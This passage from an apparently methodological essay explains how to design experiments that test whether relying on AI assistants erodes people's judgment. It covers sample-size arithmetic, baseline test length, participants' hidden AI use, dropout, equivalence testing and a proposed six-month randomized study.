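where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.2 is small for one person but matters across a population. It would move someone from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile.

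| What the calculation includes | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of 0.2, with everyone following their assignment | 15.7 ÷ 0.2² | 392 |
| 80% of one group and 40% of the other using AI | 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.08; 15.7 ÷ 0.08² | About 2,450 |
| A baseline test that correlates 0.7 with the final test | 2,450 × (1 − 0.7²) | About 1,250 |
| 30% of people dropping out | 1,250 ÷ 0.7 | About 1,790 |

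Incomplete compliance increases the required sample the most, because it shrinks the difference between the groups, and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. The baseline test reduces the required sample because it accounts for much of the variation in ability unrelated to group assignment. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2. With the same complications, detecting an effect of 0.1 would require more than 7,000 people per group.

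A baseline is this useful only if the test is long enough. Suppose the correlation between people's results on any two cases is 0.1. A standard formula then gives the expected correlation between two versions of a test with k cases each, if nobody's ability changes:

*correlation = 0.1k ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (k − 1))*

Rani and colleagues used four cases for each of their unassisted measures. With four cases, the correlation is 0.31, and the baseline reduces the sample needed by only about 10%. With 24 cases, the correlation is 0.73 and the reduction is about half. Writing 20 more good cases could therefore help a study of judgment more than recruiting hundreds of extra people.

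### Testing the same people again

In a seven-week experiment reported in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), participants did puzzles and other mental exercises with or without ChatGPT, and took the same parts of an intelligence test before and after. People may do better on questions they have seen before, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone's ability changed. The researchers also didn't record how participants used ChatGPT, so they couldn't tell who had relied on it heavily and who had ignored it.

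New questions avoid the memory problem, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Researchers can write several versions of a test and try them out on other people. They can then give each version equally often at the start and at the end, so that a change in the average score can't come from one version being harder. Trattner warns that without this step, a before-and-after difference measures neither learning nor loss of skill.

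Taking several tests a year might preserve the judgment that researchers expect to erode, because even new questions give people practice. To check for this, researchers could give only some participants a test halfway through the study and see whether they do better on the final test than the others.

Participants may also secretly use AI on tests. In surveys with 250 people, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, both platforms for recruiting participants. Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced this share but did not necessarily improve the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal text that appears too quickly or without corrections.

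Researchers often miss it when participants use AI to write their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had, which suggests that newer researchers overlooked some. The final test therefore needs live supervision.

People who gain nothing from a correct answer may not try. Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat fee in their experiments, which made it hard to distinguish lost ability from low effort. Paying for correct answers helps to measure ability, but it can hide a loss of willingness to think independently. A study should therefore measure willingness separately, with tasks that pay the same regardless of the answer.

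Dropout can make AI use look harmful when it isn't. Suppose a fifth of each group are heavy users who average 60% on the test, and everyone else averages 70%, so both groups average 68%. If half of the heavy users leave the group that has to give up AI, that group's average rises to 68.9%, and the group that kept using AI appears to be 0.9 points worse. Researchers can limit this by paying people to take the final test even if they broke the study's rules. They should also calculate how different the people who left would have to be from those who stayed to change the conclusion.

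Finally, the assistant will change during a study that lasts months. Researchers could keep an old version running, but participants might switch to a better one. It is more realistic to let the model change, record which version each person used, and enroll people in several waves so that a new release reaches them at different stages of their participation. A new model doesn't bias a randomized comparison, because it arrives on the same date for every group, but the result then applies to a mixture of models.

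### When to test, and how to interpret no difference

A test on the day the assistant disappears measures annoyance and disrupted routines as well as skill. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without AI chatbots for four days. Participants put off tasks, accepted lower-quality writing and misjudged how long their work would take. One developer said he couldn't even catch a bug. The researchers interpreted the disruption as a sign that people had organized their work around the tool, not as evidence of lost skill. The study didn't test skill, so it can't show whether participants had lost any.

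Waiting one or two weeks after people stop using AI before testing them lets the disruption of losing it pass. A recovery phase can then distinguish being out of practice from lasting loss. Everyone practices without AI for a few hours and takes another test. If the AI users catch up with the others, they were out of practice. If the gap remains, they either lost a skill that takes longer to rebuild or never had it.

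Finding no difference at the end wouldn't prove that AI is harmless, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Researchers can address this with an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest difference that would matter. They conclude that the groups are practically equal only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them falls within that limit in both directions. If the limit is 3 points, an interval from −1 to +2 shows equivalence, but one from −6 to +4 is inconclusive.

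Demonstrating equivalence takes slightly more people than detecting a difference. If the true difference is zero, the 15.7 in the sample-size formula becomes about 17.1, which raises the requirement from 1,790 to about 1,950 people per group.

### A six-month study of judgment

The following study could detect a moderate loss of judgment. It would recruit 6,000 adults who began using an AI assistant every week within the past year and who ask it about news, health or money. Choosing recent users means that less of any harm would have happened before the study began. Everyone would agree in advance to accept any of three assignments, with 2,000 people in each:

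- Usual use: people use a standard assistant however they like.
- Own attempt first: the same assistant asks for a tentative conclusion and a reason before it answers questions about news, health or money.
- Restricted use: people form their own conclusions on these three subjects, with web search but without AI. They can use the assistant for everything else, and anyone can ask it about an urgent medical problem.

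The restricted group would receive an extra $100 a month, or $1.2 million in total if everyone stayed. Anyone could stop following the restriction and still be paid for taking the tests.

Each test would contain 24 new cases. In one, a person is considering a supplement for joint pain. The file contains a company's trial with 30 patients, a larger independent trial that found no benefit, an enthusiastic news story, and a recommendation from an adviser who ignored the larger trial. Participants would say whether the evidence supports taking the supplement, supports not taking it, or doesn't settle the question, and how sure they are. Half of the recommendations would contain a planted error like this one. The cases are invented, so nobody would act on them. Researchers would explain the errors after the last test.

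Experts would set the answers beforehand, and researchers would discard any case on which the experts disagreed. Six of the 24 cases would cover subjects outside the restricted topics, such as a dispute at work, to test whether any change in judgment extends to them. Participants would take the test under live supervision and earn money for each correct answer.

| Time | What participants do |
|---|---|
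| Start | Go ten days without AI on the three subjects, then take the baseline test and receive their assignment |
| Months 1 to 6 | Follow their assignment; a random third also take a test after three months |
| End of month 6 | Go ten days without AI on the three subjects, then take the main test |
| Next two weeks | Practice on similar cases with feedback and no AI, then take the recovery test |
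| Month 12 | Take a follow-up test |

Having everyone go without AI before both the baseline and the main test keeps the conditions the same. It also lets people who can't tolerate the restriction drop out before random assignment.

After the main test, participants would get eight more cases for a flat fee, this time with the assistant available. Researchers would record whether participants opened the sources or wrote down a view before asking the assistant. This would measure how readily they think for themselves, which the paid cases in the main test could miss.

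The primary outcome would be the share of the 24 cases that people judge correctly on the main test. Researchers would compare everyone assigned to usual use with everyone assigned to restricted use, adjusting for baseline scores. If 80% of the usual-use group and 40% of the restricted group consulted AI on these subjects, a 3-point effect of use (0.2 standard deviations, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points) would appear as a 1.2-point difference between the groups. The limit for equivalence would therefore be 1.2 points. If a pilot study found a smaller difference in use, the researchers would need more people or a stricter restriction.

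With 1,400 people left in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.8 points on either side of the estimate, and the 90% interval about 0.7. The table shows three possible results.

| Usual use minus restricted use | Interval used for the decision | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 points | 95%: −2.3 to −0.7 | Harm, because the whole interval is below zero |
| −0.7 points | 95%: −1.5 to +0.1; 90%: −1.4 to 0.0 | Unresolved |
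| −0.2 points | 90%: −0.9 to +0.5 | No difference large enough to matter |

A difference of −1.5 points would imply that using AI lowered scores by about 1.5 ÷ 0.4 = 3.75 points among people whose use depended on their assignment. Comparing each group with its own baseline would show whether the difference came from deskilling or never-skilling.
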